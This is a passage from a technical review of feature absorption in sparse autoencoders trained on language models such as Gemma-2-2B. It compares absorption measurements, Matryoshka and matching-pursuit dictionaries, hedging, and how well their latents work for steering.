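Absorption can also be partial. When Chanin and colleagues varied the parent feature's strength, the parent latent usually still fired weakly when parent and child occurred together. At full parent strength its value was 0.22, compared with 1.00 when the parent occurred alone. At three quarters of that strength, it did not fire alongside the child. The child latent adds parent and child to the reconstruction in a fixed ratio, so the SAE uses the parent latent for small corrections. In another variant, where the child occurred without its parent 5 per cent of the time, the parent latent's value when both were present fell only to 0.67.

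Absorption doesn't require an explicit sparsity penalty. A Top-K SAE keeps only the $K$ largest latent values on each token and sets the rest to zero. Absorption frees one of those $K$ places for another latent, which improves the reconstruction. Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in a toy version of a closely related design.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), a theoretical paper, treats absorption as a kind of feature splitting in which one of the pieces is a leftover category. When "starts with L" splits into capital and lowercase, every word falls under one of two latents with obvious meanings. Absorption instead splits "starts with S" into latents for particular words, such as "short", and one latent for all the remaining S words. This last latent looks like it represents the whole letter, because the examples that activate it all start with S and give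 no sign that other S words are missing.

### A letter latent that is silent on "short"

Chanin and colleagues found a clear case of absorption in a Gemma Scope SAE at layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, with 16 thousand latents and an L0 of 59. Latent 6510 appears to represent "starts with S" and detects such words with an F1 score of 0.81. It doesn't fire on "short", although the model can give that word's first letter. Latent 1085, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and similar forms, fires instead.

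To test whether latent 1085 also represents the first letter, they trained a linear classifier, or probe, to recognise S words from the model's activations, and its weights give a direction for "starts with S". Latent 1085's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe direction, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But a latent's contribution along the probe direction is its activation multiplied by this similarity, and latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 does on other S words. Latent 1085 therefore adds about as much of the S direction as latent 6510 normally would.

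This doesn't yet show that the model uses that part of the latent. Chanin and colleagues gave the model a prompt that listed a few words with their first letters and ended with "short", leaving the model to supply the letter. They measured its preference for the right answer as

$$m = g_y - \frac{1}{25}\sum_{l \neq y} g_l$$

where $g_l$ is the model's score for letter $l$ and $y$ is the correct letter. Then they set each active latent to zero in turn. Ablating latent 1085 lowered $m$ by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect close to 0.5.

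They then repeated the ablation after removing the probe direction from latent 1085. If $p$ is the probe direction scaled to length one, the remaining part of the decoder direction is

$$d' = d - (d \cdot p)\,p$$

Subtracting this remainder from the activation had no significant effect on the model's answer. The decoder direction has a cosine of 0.12 with the probe, so the part along the probe makes up only about 1.4 per cent of its squared length ($0.12^2 \approx 0.014$), yet that part was responsible for the model's ability to name the letter. Nothing in a description of latent 1085 would lead a reader to expect this, and ablating latent 6510 to remove the letter S would not affect "short".

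### Measuring absorption

To count such cases, Chanin and colleagues define an absorption rate, which they calculate separately for each letter:

1. Find the letter's main latents with the same test that detects splits, so that a letter with separate capital and lowercase latents has two.
2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which every main latent is silent. If there are more than 200, take a random sample of 200.
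3. Estimate the effect of ablating each active latent on these words, using integrated gradients, a cheaper approximation to running every ablation.
4. Count a word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0.

The rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words the probe classifies correctly:

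$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{absorbed words}}{\text{words the probe classifies correctly}}$$

Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting cases, and they expect a fairly wide range of thresholds to give similar results. Most absorbing latents have a similarity of 0.05 to 0.15 with the probe, well above the cut-off, and any required lead between 0.5 and 3.0 should work about equally well.

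The metric probably undercounts absorption. It misses words where two or more latents share the absorbed direction, because none of them then exceeds the others by a large enough margin. It also misses partial absorption, because it requires that the main latents not activate at all.

The ablation test for absorption doesn't work in the later layers of Gemma-2-2B either. Around layer 18, attention copies the first letter from the word to the position where the model answers. After that, editing the word's activation no longer changes the answer, so every ablation effect is close to zero. Chanin and colleagues therefore measured only layers 0 to 17. They believe that absorption continues in later layers, and suggest detecting it by measuring how much of the probe direction a latent contributes. This works at any layer, but it can't show that the model uses the contribution.

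### How absorption changes with width and L0

In the Gemma Scope SAEs with 16 thousand and 65 thousand latents, absorption rates were higher in wider SAEs and in sparser ones. Chanin and colleagues saw no obvious pattern across layers, but the rates differed greatly between letters. Feature splitting also became more common as L0 fell. The researchers also found absorption in smaller sets of SAEs, including Top-K SAEs, that they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

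*HiPACE* (2026), a later paper on absorption, describes this result as absorption getting worse with width. That is accurate but leaves out the role of sparsity, and two widths are weak evidence of a trend. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) provide a better comparison in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. They studied 36 SAEs from the benchmark SAEBench, all trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Half were Top-K SAEs and half were ReLU SAEs, which use an L1 penalty and whose latents fire whenever their input is positive. Each kind came in widths of 4 thousand, 16 thousand and 65 thousand, at six levels of sparsity.

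Zhang and colleagues ran these SAEs on 168,964 tokens made up of English letters, using the second kind of test, without ablation. A token counted as absorbed if the letter's main latents were inactive and another latent supplied at least 40 per cent of the activation's component along the probe direction. The average absorption rate was 22 to 32 per cent in the widest Top-K SAEs at an L0 of 20 to 40. It was at most 2.4 per cent in every Top-K SAE with an L0 of 160 or more, and at most 7.8 per cent in the ReLU SAEs.

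They also give more detailed figures for a few Top-K SAEs, which make it possible to change width while keeping L0 at 40, and then to raise L0 in the wide dictionary. All the figures are averages over the 26 letters:

| | 4 thousand latents, L0 40 | 65 thousand, L0 40 | 65 thousand, L0 160 | 65 thousand, L0 640 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the main latent's firings that are on the right letter (precision) | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
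| F1 of the main latent | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| Share of the letter's tokens where only a narrower latent fires | 2% | 35% | 4% | 0% |
| Number of letters for which the latent fires on at least half the tokens | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 8.9 |

At a fixed L0, the wider dictionary's letter latents have fewer false positives but miss far more tokens. A latent with the average precision and F1 would fire on about 82 per cent of its letter's tokens in the narrow dictionary and about 26 per cent in the wide one. Raising L0 to 160 recovers most of the missed tokens but brings back false positives. At an L0 of 640, absorption is gone, but the typical letter latent fires on most of the tokens of nearly nine letters.

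This supports the sceptics, though the same figures could mean either that width is harmful or that L0 should rise with width. Forty active latents are about 1 per cent of the narrow dictionary and only 0.06 per cent of the wide one, so the wide one has many more specific latents to fit into the same forty places. None of the three wide dictionaries in the table has letter latents with as high an F1 as the narrow one, but Zhang and colleagues tried only six values of L0, and a value in between might do better.

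The same SAEs show roughly how finely a broad concept splits. Zhang and colleagues took the tokens on which a letter's latent fires in a Top-K SAE with 4 thousand latents. They then looked in the 65-thousand-latent SAE for latents that fire on those tokens at least half of the time they fire at all. At an L0 of 40 there were typically 579 such fragments per letter. Together they covered 75 per cent of the original tokens, with about two fragments firing on each covered token. At an L0 of 160 there were 1,922. Absorption is rare at that L0, so the presence of many narrow latents doesn't mean that the broad one has stopped working. Many of the fragments may be word latents that the smaller dictionary lacked.

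Wider dictionaries may also detect rare concepts less reliably, although people build them mainly to cover such concepts. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) measures sensitivity, or how reliably latents fire where they should, in Top-K SAEs for GPT-2. As width rose from 3,072 to 12,288, average sensitivity fell from 0.650 to 0.585 for rare features but held steady for common ones. The drop was smaller in SAEs trained on fewer tokens. Absorption seems an unlikely explanation, since it mainly affects the broader concept in a pair. The number of active latents also grew with width, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of width.

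Only one of Chanin and colleagues' experiments comes close to steering. They tried to make Gemma-2-2B give the wrong first letter for a word by setting the correct letter's latent to zero and raising a random other letter's latent to its usual value. This worked better with 16k-latent dictionaries than with 65k-latent ones, and best at an L0 of about 75 to 150. At layers 7 to 9, the best SAEs replaced the letter to a substantial degree on average. The answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others. Absorption could explain the unaffected words, because zeroing a latent that is already inactive does nothing. But the experiment removed one letter and added another at once, so it doesn't show which edit failed.

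### Are absorbing latents really sub-concepts?

In the toy model, a child takes over part of its parent. Zhang and colleagues tested whether real absorption works this way. They found 7,067 absorbing latents in the 31 SAEs that had any, counting only latents that took over the letter's direction on at least three test tokens. They compared the tokens that activate each absorber with those that activate the letter's main latent, and counted one set as inside the other if the other contained at least 70 per cent of its tokens. No absorber's set was inside the main latent's set, and in 99.99 per cent of cases neither set was inside the other. They conclude that absorption is an overlap between two concepts, neither of which is part of the other.

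The 99.99 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because full absorption would produce it even for a perfect parent and child. In the toy model, the child latent fires only where the parent latent does not, so their activations never overlap, even though the child concept lies entirely inside the parent concept. The better evidence is that about half of the tokens on which absorbers fire do not start with the letter, whereas a true child of "starts with S" would fire only on words that start with S.

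In the Top-K SAE with 4 thousand latents and an L0 of 40, the main latent for S fires on 77 per cent of tokens that start with S and misses 682 in the test set. Other latents absorb 486 of these, and latent 2108 alone absorbs 306. Only 56 per cent of the tokens that activate latent 2108 start with S. The others have "st" somewhere else, as in "isStatic" and "RestController", so the latent represents the letter sequence "st" wherever it occurs. The main latent doesn't exactly represent "starts with S" either, since the main latents for letters also tend to fire on tokens with their letter in second place. Both concepts apply to "stasis", and the SAE uses the more specific one.

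Many other absorbers represent a word together with its translations, such as "home", "hogar", "hjem" and "zuhause". Such a latent can supply the letter H for the first three words but not for "zuhause". The "short" latent is much closer to a true child because it fires on forms of one word. It comes from layer 3, whereas Zhang and colleagues worked at layer 12, where latents may reflect meaning more and spelling less. If so, each description could be right for its own layer, but neither group compared the two layers.

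The original explanation in terms of sparsity can be adapted to concepts that merely overlap. Suppose that the broad concept is present on a share $q$ of the tokens where the specific latent fires, and that this latent's value is always 1. If the broad latent stays silent on those tokens and the specific latent writes an amount $\delta$ of the broad direction, the expected squared error is

$$q(1-\delta)^2 + (1-q)\,\delta^2$$

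This is smallest at $\delta = q$, where it equals $q(1-q)$. In return, the SAE uses one fewer latent on a share $q$ of these tokens. If each active latent costs $\lambda$, absorption pays when $\lambda q > q(1-q)$, or

$$\lambda > 1 - q$$

For a true child, $q$ is 1 and any sparsity penalty is enough for absorption to lower the loss. If half of an absorber's tokens don't start with the letter, $\lambda$ must be more than half the squared length of the broad direction. Absorption therefore needs a stronger penalty when the concepts only partly overlap. This fits the observation that absorption almost disappears from Top-K SAEs at an L0 of 160, although those SAEs limit the number of active latents instead of penalizing each one.

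Zhang and colleagues also looked at why the letter latent doesn't fire in Top-K SAEs. At $K = 20$, its input was positive on 85 to 96 per cent of the tokens where only a narrower latent fired, compared with 2 to 12 per cent for a random latent. It had usually detected the letter, but other latents had larger values and filled all 20 places. In the less sparse SAEs, with $K = 80$ and above, the letter latent was far below the cutoff, typically ranking between 500th and 2,900th, so letting a few more latents through in a trained SAE would not make it fire.

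### How much absorption explains

Absorption is much less concentrated than the example of "short" suggests. In sparse Top-K SAEs with 16 thousand or 65 thousand latents, Zhang and colleagues found that each absorber takes only about 1 per cent of the tokens that the letter's main latent misses, while all of a letter's absorbers together take 50 to 71 per cent. In the 65-thousand-latent SAE with an L0 of 40, a letter has about 79 absorbers, and 26 are needed to account for half of the absorbed tokens. In the 4-thousand-latent SAE, by contrast, the "st" latent alone takes 45 per cent of the tokens that the S latent misses.

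Across all the SAEs, only 19 per cent of the missed tokens are cases of absorption. (For this figure, Zhang and colleagues define the letter's latent slightly differently, as the most specific latent that fires on at least 70 per cent of the letter's tokens.) The sparsest ReLU SAEs have no real letter latent, and on many tokens no other latent takes over. The model itself may also represent the letter weakly. For example, letter latents often miss Indonesian verbs with the prefix "ber-". Of 84 such verbs that the probe classified correctly and the letter's latent missed, only one was a case of absorption.

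A high miss rate is therefore poor evidence of absorption, and the two have a correlation of only 0.15 across the 36 SAEs. This means that reducing absorption, for example with a Matryoshka SAE, would leave many misses in place. These results don't undermine the absorption rate that Chanin and colleagues reported, because they counted a word as absorbed only when another latent demonstrably supplied its letter. They also offered absorption as only a partial explanation for missed words.

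Both groups studied the first letters of words, where researchers can easily check which words a latent should fire on. Chanin and colleagues are more concerned about concepts such as bias and deception, for which a latent with hidden exceptions could be dangerous, but neither group measured absorption for these. Zhang and colleagues set their thresholds by hand and added some of their analyses after seeing the first results.

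The sceptics' central claim holds up for letters. At a fixed, low L0, the broad latents in a wider Top-K dictionary miss more of their concept, and other latents carry much of what is missing. These other latents do not form a neat set of sub-concepts that a user could add back. A user who wanted every latent that carries a single letter in the 65-thousand-latent dictionary would have to collect dozens, and about half of the tokens on which they fire start with a different letter.

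## The case for structure: Matryoshka and other hierarchical dictionaries

An ordinary SAE absorbs the letter S into a latent for "short" because training scores only the combined reconstruction from all latents, regardless of which one supplies the S. Supporters of structured dictionaries blame this training target more than dictionary width. They add targets that favour separate latents for broad concepts, so that one dictionary can have both a latent for Alcatraz and a latent for San Francisco with no gaps in when it fires. Their main design is the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls.

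### How nested reconstructions protect broad latents

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, number the latents from 1 to $M$ and train the SAE to reconstruct each activation several times. The encoder computes all the latent values once, as usual. The decoder then makes one reconstruction from the first $m_1$ latents, another from the first $m_2$, and so on, until the last one uses the whole dictionary. Each of these opening stretches of the list is a prefix, and every prefix contains all the shorter ones:

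$$\hat{x}_i = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{j=1}^{m_i} z_j\, d_j, \qquad m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n = M$$

The loss adds up the squared errors of all $n$ reconstructions:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert x - \hat{x}_i \rVert_2^2 + \gamma\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

The final term is a standard way to keep latents from going dead. The main experiment uses an SAE with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with five prefixes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. The first 2,048 latents contribute to all five reconstructions, and the last 34,816 only to the fifth.

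Suppose the latent for "starts with S" is in the first group and the latent for "short" is in the last. Four of the five reconstructions then exclude the "short" latent. If the "starts with S" latent does not fire on "short", those four lose the S direction and their errors rise.

The parent-and-child model from the previous section shows the size of the effect. There, $\delta$ ran from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption), and the parent latent had the value $1-\delta$ when the child was present. A reconstruction without the child latent then contains only $(1-\delta) f_1$, which leaves a squared error of $1 + \delta^2$. Take an SAE with two reconstructions, one from the parent latent alone and one from both latents, each with its own L1 penalty. The part of the loss that depends on $\delta$ is

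$$p_{12}\,(\delta^2 - 2\lambda\delta)$$

where $p_{12}$ is the probability of parent and child together. The minimum is at $\delta = \lambda$. With a penalty of 0.1, the parent latent loses a tenth of its value on the child's tokens, whereas in an ordinary SAE it would fall silent.

This protection works only if the child's latent is in a later group than the parent's. If both are in the same group, every reconstruction includes both or neither, and absorption lowers the loss as before. More than half of the latents in the Gemma SAE are in the last group, so moderately narrow concepts there can still lose cases to even narrower ones. The loss also doesn't require broad concepts to come first. A small first group reduces error most by covering common, strong concepts, which will often be broad.

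### Random and fixed prefixes

Nabeshima's version of the method draws prefix lengths at random for each training batch. In a toy experiment, it used ten prefixes per batch from a distribution that favours short ones, and always included the full dictionary. For any two latents, a prefix therefore sometimes includes one but not the other, though this seldom happens with neighbours in the list. With fixed groups, the prefix lengths stay the same throughout training, so no prefix ever separates latents within a group.

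The toy data had 20 concepts in a tree, where a child concept could occur only with its parent. An ordinary SAE with 20 latents absorbed parent concepts into the child latents. The Matryoshka SAE kept the parent latents active and recovered the true directions with only slight mixing.

Bussmann and colleagues saw the same pattern in a small language model for children's stories. An ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one that fired on female words, including "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the closest match did not fire on "Lily" or "Sue", which now had their own latents. A Matryoshka SAE with about 25,000 latents had separate latents for both names and also a general one that covered them. A user would want this for steering, since one dictionary contains both the broad concept and the individual names.

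On Gemma-2-2B, random and fixed prefixes gave similar results at a width of 16 thousand. Random prefixes did slightly worse at probing and at one of the concept-removal tests, and they may be harder to run across several processors. Bussmann and colleagues therefore used fixed prefixes for their main experiments. The number of prefixes had a larger effect. Ten reduced absorption a little further than five, but the reconstructions preserved the model's predictions less well and the latents were harder to interpret. Three gave results closer to those of an ordinary SAE.

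### Results on Gemma-2-2B

Bussmann and colleagues compared their SAEs with six other designs from SAEBench, using the same training data in the same order. The closest comparison is with BatchTopK, because the Matryoshka SAEs for Gemma choose their active latents in the same way and differ only in the loss. The numbers below are for dictionaries of 65 thousand latents at an L0 of 40:

| Test | What the researchers edit | What they score | Matryoshka compared with BatchTopK |
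|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption | nothing | cases where another latent takes over a first letter | 0.05 against 0.49 |
| Splitting | nothing | latents needed per first letter | 1 against 3 |
| Decoder similarity | nothing | cosine between each direction and its nearest neighbour | substantially lower |
| Sparse probing | nothing | how well a single latent detects a concept | better at every L0 |
| Spurious correlation removal | ablate the latents for an unwanted concept | accuracy of a classifier on the wanted concept | better |
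| Targeted probe perturbation | ablate the latents for one concept | accuracy of classifiers for that concept and others | better |
| Reconstruction | nothing | variance explained | 70 per cent against 72 per cent |
| Preserved predictions | replace the activation with its reconstruction | the model's error in predicting text | about equal at higher L0s |

The drop in absorption is the clearest result. The BatchTopK figure is higher than the 22 to 32 per cent that Zhang and colleagues found in Top-K SAEs of this width, but they used a different definition and a different kind of SAE. The probing results are also useful because misses of every kind lower the scores, and most of the misses that Zhang and colleagues counted were not absorption. These results cover 35 classification tasks on professions, sentiment, languages, code and news, so the advantage isn't confined to spelling.

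The lower decoder similarity suggests fewer compound latents. Bussmann and colleagues checked this with meta-SAEs like the one that decomposed the Einstein direction. For dictionaries of 36,864 latents, the meta-SAE explained 55 per cent of the variance in BatchTopK directions and 42 per cent in Matryoshka directions. The BatchTopK figure rose with dictionary width, while the Matryoshka figure stayed roughly constant. Less overlap should mean that steering along one direction disturbs fewer other concepts, though none of these tests involved steering.

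Only the two concept-removal tests edit individual concepts. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as text in which profession and gender always go together. The researchers ablate the latents most closely tied to gender and see whether the classifier gets better at recognising professions. In targeted probe perturbation, they ablate the latents for one class and check whether the classifier for that class gets worse while the others do not. The Matryoshka SAEs beat all six other designs on both tests.

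These tests therefore measure something close to reach and side effects, but only for removing a concept. They also score a classifier that reads activations, not the text the model writes. Even when the classifier can no longer detect a concept, the concept can still affect the text through directions the classifier doesn't use. The test of preserved predictions does run the rest of the model, but it replaces the entire activation, so it doesn't measure control over one concept.

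Bussmann and colleagues also trained SAEs at widths of 4, 16 and 65 thousand latents, averaging results over L0s of 40, 80 and 160. On nearly every test, the Matryoshka SAEs improved or held steady as width increased, while other designs often got worse. A fixed L0 constrains wide dictionaries more, as the letter experiments showed, but the Matryoshka SAEs were under the same constraint. This is good evidence that the usual training objective causes much of the damage that sceptics attribute to width.

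The advantage did not carry over to models that play board games, where researchers know the true state of the board and can check whether latents represent it. Matryoshka SAEs did about as well as other designs at an L0 of up to 150 and slightly worse above that. Bussmann and colleagues suggest that an L0 above 150 is unusually high for a chess model whose activations have only 512 dimensions.

### The cost in reconstruction and training

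The loss of two percentage points in variance explained results from the method. Without absorption, an SAE needs more active latents to represent the same concepts, which leaves fewer for other concepts. Training with five groups also took about 50 per cent longer.

Neither drawback makes steering less precise by itself, because additive steering and the usual form of clamping both preserve the variance that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. But if that variance includes a concept that would otherwise have had a latent, the user has no latent for steering it.

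Giving the shorter prefixes less weight narrows the gap between Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs in how well their reconstructions preserve the model's predictions. Bussmann and colleagues tested a variant that weighted each reconstruction by the number of latents it added. After a short training run, it preserved predictions about as well as a BatchTopK SAE, but absorption and spurious correlation removal were worse than with equal weights. They kept equal weights because the gap closed anyway with more training, greater width or a higher L0.

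### Hedging in the inner groups

The first group of a Matryoshka SAE is in effect a narrow SAE, so Chanin and colleagues argue that the design reduces absorption but increases hedging. The first group in the Gemma SAE has only 2,048 latents, within the range where they found hedging to be worst.

A small calculation shows how this affects the direction used for steering. Suppose that a parent latent always has the value 1 when its concept is present, and that its direction is $f_1 + c f_2$, where $c$ is the share of the child. Let $q$ be the probability of the child when the parent is present, and give the short reconstruction a weight of $\beta$ and the full one a weight of 1. In the full reconstruction, the child's own latent can correct the total whenever the child is present, so $c$ causes an error only when the parent occurs alone. The expected error is

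$$E(c) = \beta\big[(1-q)\,c^2 + q\,(1-c)^2\big] + (1-q)\,c^2$$

and it is lowest at

$$c = \frac{\beta q}{\beta + 1 - q}$$

If the child accompanies the parent a fifth of the time, a single-latent SAE mixes in a 0.20 share of the child. With equal weights on one short and one full reconstruction, the share is 0.11. With five equally weighted groups and the child in the last one, four reconstructions lack the child's latent, so $\beta$ is effectively 4 and the share rises to 0.17. Rare children have a small $q$ and contribute little, so a Matryoshka latent for sport might promote football noticeably more than curling.

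An ordinary SAE with full absorption has $c = 0$ in this model. Its parent latent should give a better direction for adding the parent concept than the Matryoshka latent, but should be worse for removing it because it does not fire on the child's tokens. This prediction assumes two idealised concepts and no sparsity penalty, and Chanin and colleagues did not test it, since they did not steer with either kind of SAE.

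Their proposed remedy is to tune the weights. For a parent latent's encoder, absorption subtracts some of each child's direction, while hedging adds some, so the right balance should make the two cancel. The balanced loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \beta_i \big(\lVert x - \hat{x}_i \rVert_2^2 + \lambda S_i\big) + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

where $S_i$ is the sparsity penalty on prefix $i$. Equal weights give a standard Matryoshka SAE, and zero weight on everything but the full reconstruction gives an ordinary one.

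In a toy model with one parent and three equally common children, an inner weight of 0.25 gave a nearly perfect result. When the children accompanied the parent 2, 20 and 50 per cent of the time, no single weight worked for all of them. At the best value, about 0.17, the parent latent still absorbed the rarest child slightly and hedged towards the most common one. Both experiments started the SAE at the correct solution and checked how far training moved it, so they don't show that an SAE would find the balance from a random start.

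Chanin and colleagues then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using five nested groups, the innermost with 128 latents. They multiplied the weight by a constant at each step inwards and did ten training runs for each constant. A constant of about 0.75, which gives the innermost group roughly a third of the full weight, did better than a standard Matryoshka or an ordinary SAE on targeted probe perturbation, splitting and sparse probing, and absorption stayed low.

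Spurious correlation removal instead improved at higher constants. Chanin and colleagues expected the two removal tests to agree and could not explain why they did not. Bussmann and colleagues' weighting also made spurious correlation removal worse. With their five standard groups, it would roughly halve the weight at each step inwards, a sharper reduction than with a constant of 0.75. The best weights may therefore depend on which concept a user wants to remove, and neither team tested whether the rebalanced directions are better for adding a concept.

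### When sparsity removes the narrow latents

*HiPACE* raises a different concern, which is that nested training may give up narrow latents too easily. Its model has a family of related concepts, such as fruit with the members apple, banana and pear. The parent has a direction $v$ of length one. Each member adds a residual of its own, $\rho\, r_i$, where the directions $r_i$ also have length one and are at right angles to $v$ and to each other. The number $\rho$ measures how much the members differ. An activation with a set $S$ of $k$ members present is

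$$x = \sum_{i \in S} (v + \rho\, r_i) = k\,v + \rho \sum_{i \in S} r_i$$

An ordinary SAE can represent this with one latent per member, each of which writes $v + \rho\, r_i$. The reconstruction is perfect, and the sparsity cost is $\lambda k$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty for each active latent. It can also use a single latent for the parent. That costs only $\lambda$ but leaves out all the residuals, for a squared error of $\rho^2 k$. The parent latent alone is cheaper when $\lambda + \rho^2 k < \lambda k$, which for two or more members means

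$$\lambda > \lambda_c = \rho^2\,\frac{k}{k-1}$$

In a Matryoshka SAE, *HiPACE* supposes that the smallest prefix already has a latent for the parent. Later latents then need to supply only the residuals. Each costs $\lambda$ and reduces the error by $\rho^2$, so it stays silent whenever

$$\lambda > \lambda_c^{\text{Mat}} = \rho^2$$

The difference between the thresholds is greatest when few members are present:

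| Members present, $k$ | Ordinary threshold | Matryoshka threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none: one member latent is always cheaper | $\rho^2$ |
| 2 | $2\rho^2$ | $\rho^2$ |
| 5 | $1.25\rho^2$ | $\rho^2$ |
| 20 | $1.05\rho^2$ | $\rho^2$ |

Between the two thresholds, an ordinary SAE still uses separate latents for apple and banana, while the Matryoshka SAE represents both only as fruit. The gap between the thresholds is largest when a single word names one member, as it usually does. Losing the separate latents would be a disadvantage for someone who wants to steer towards bananas. But the ordinary SAE in this comparison has no latent for fruit, since each member latent carries its own copy of $v$, so someone who wants to steer towards fruit in general would prefer the Matryoshka SAE.

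*HiPACE* uses "absorption" to mean the collapse of a family into its parent, which is nearly the reverse of a letter latent failing to fire on "short" because a word latent fires instead. As the paper points out, its claim that Matryoshka training lowers the threshold for absorption therefore doesn't contradict the finding that such training reduces absorption in the sense used here.

The Matryoshka threshold depends on the smallest prefix having a latent aligned with the parent, which is an assumption. *HiPACE* argues for it using a prefix of one latent, but concedes that the argument needs a further condition, because the average activation in its model contains some of every member's residual as well as $v$. Hedging would also tilt the latent toward these residuals. In a real SAE, the first group may have thousands of latents for far more families, so many families may have no parent latent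 there.

The evidence for the thresholds is also mostly about ordinary SAEs. *HiPACE* compared the losses exactly on synthetic data for 30 combinations of family size and $\rho^2$, and the switch always came within 6 per cent of the predicted point. This confirms the calculation but doesn't show that training finds the option with the lower loss. When it trained Top-K SAEs on 16 combinations, 12 switched about where predicted. The four exceptions were all in the largest families, where the SAEs kept the parent latent along with latents for some of the residuals.

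*HiPACE* tested the theory on a real language model, using Top-K SAEs for Pythia-160m and families of nouns from the dictionary database WordNet. In a preregistered test, the researchers predicted a correlation of −0.6 or lower between a family's threshold and how often its members shared a most active latent. They found +0.41, which they traced to differences in family size. They then developed another measure, based on whether decoder directions resemble the parent more than its members, and finalized it before applying it to new families. The correlations there were −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11, in the predicted direction. These results support the ordering that the theory predicts for ordinary SAEs, but they do not test the lower Matryoshka threshold.

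The study also ruled out hedging because the encoder and decoder directions matched closely, with a median cosine of 0.94. A close match is weak evidence against hedging. Absorption makes the two directions differ, but hedging mixes the same features into both, as Chanin and colleagues showed.

*HiPACE* ran a small steering test on layer 6 of Pythia-160m. Adding either a family's parent direction or a child direction raised the model's score for the correct category, relative to other categories, by a median of 0.052. Reversing the parent direction lowered the score by 0.047, and random directions had almost no effect. This suggests that steering a model towards a category may not require a separate latent for it. However, the effects were very small, and the test did not show whether steering along the banana direction promotes other fruit or only bananas.

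### Matching pursuit

Matching-pursuit SAEs change the encoder instead of the loss. An ordinary encoder computes every latent from the same activation in one step. Matching pursuit, an older algorithm from signal processing, picks the latent whose direction fits the activation best, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the search on the remainder. If $R_t$ is what remains after $t$ steps and each direction has length one, then

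$$j_t = \arg\max_j\; d_j^{\top} R_{t-1}, \qquad R_t = R_{t-1} - (d_{j_t}^{\top} R_{t-1})\, d_{j_t}$$

A broad latent can represent what a family of concepts has in common, and narrower latents then respond only to the differences. This gives a hierarchy without prefixes, because the activation determines the order of the latents.

The algorithm does not guarantee that the broad latent comes first. Suppose a dictionary has a parent latent with direction $f_1$ and a child latent that has absorbed it, with direction $(f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt{2}$. On the activation $f_1 + f_2$, the parent scores 1 and the child about 1.41. The algorithm picks the child, which leaves no residual, so the parent does not fire. A limit on the number of steps would favour such a dictionary for the same reason that ordinary sparsity does.

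### Steering scores by architecture

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) make the broadest comparison of steering across SAE designs, but they do not include Matryoshka SAEs. They trained 90 SAEs with 16 thousand latents each on Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B, using five designs (ReLU, Gated, JumpReLU, Top-K and BatchTopK) and six levels of L0 from about 50 to 820. For each SAE, they steered with 100 latents and graded the text with AxBench. They chose the steering strength on half of the prompts and scored the other half.

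The average score, on a scale from 0 to 2, was 0.133 for Gemma-2-2B, 0.142 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.171 for Qwen, so most of these latents steered poorly, whatever the design. When Wang and colleagues kept only latents with a large effect on the model's predictions, scores improved for all five designs. No design dominated, but BatchTopK's gains were the most consistent. The Matryoshka SAEs for Gemma are built on BatchTopK, so a structured dictionary can at least start from a design that steers reasonably well by this measure.

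Their main question was whether SAEs with easily interpretable latents also steer better. They used Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Across all 90 SAEs it was 0.30, so for about 65 per cent of pairs the more interpretable SAE also had the higher steering score. The relation varied by design:

| Design | Agreement between interpretability and steering ($\tau$) |
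|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 0.42 |
| Top-K | 0.39 |
| ReLU | 0.36 |
| BatchTopK | 0.32 |
| Gated | −0.20 |

The Gated figure is not clearly different from zero, since each row covers only 18 SAEs. Agreement was strongest in the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54 for an L0 of about 50, and disappeared at the highest L0s. Interpretability differs from low absorption, and Matryoshka latents are only about as interpretable as BatchTopK ones. Still, these results are a reason not to assume that a dictionary that scores better on tests of its latents will also steer better. Wang and colleagues also measured absorption in the same SAEs, but did not report whether those with less absorption had higher steering scores.

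A limited search found no study that compares Matryoshka and ordinary SAEs for steering a model's text. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) tests latents from Gemma Scope and from BatchTopK SAEs for Llama and Qwen models. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) compares Top-K SAEs with and without a penalty on their weights. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) steers Gemma-3-12B with three latents from Gemma Scope 2, Google's SAE collection for Gemma 3 models. It steers only with latents from that collection, so it cannot show how training the dictionary differently would change the results.

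If AxBench were run on a Matryoshka SAE with latents sampled at random, as Wang and colleagues sampled them, the score would mostly reflect narrow latents, while the case for structure is mainly about broad ones. The first group makes up only one thirty-second of the latents in the Gemma SAE, so a sample of 100 would include about three from that group. AxBench also takes its concepts from each SAE's own latents, so two SAEs would be tested on different concepts, and a dictionary's score would not fall if it lacked a broad concept altogether. A fairer comparison would choose the concepts first, such as female characters in a story, and then steer towards and away from each one with the best latent from each dictionary. Grading would also have to count how many kinds of female character appear or disappear, which AxBench's concept grade does not do.

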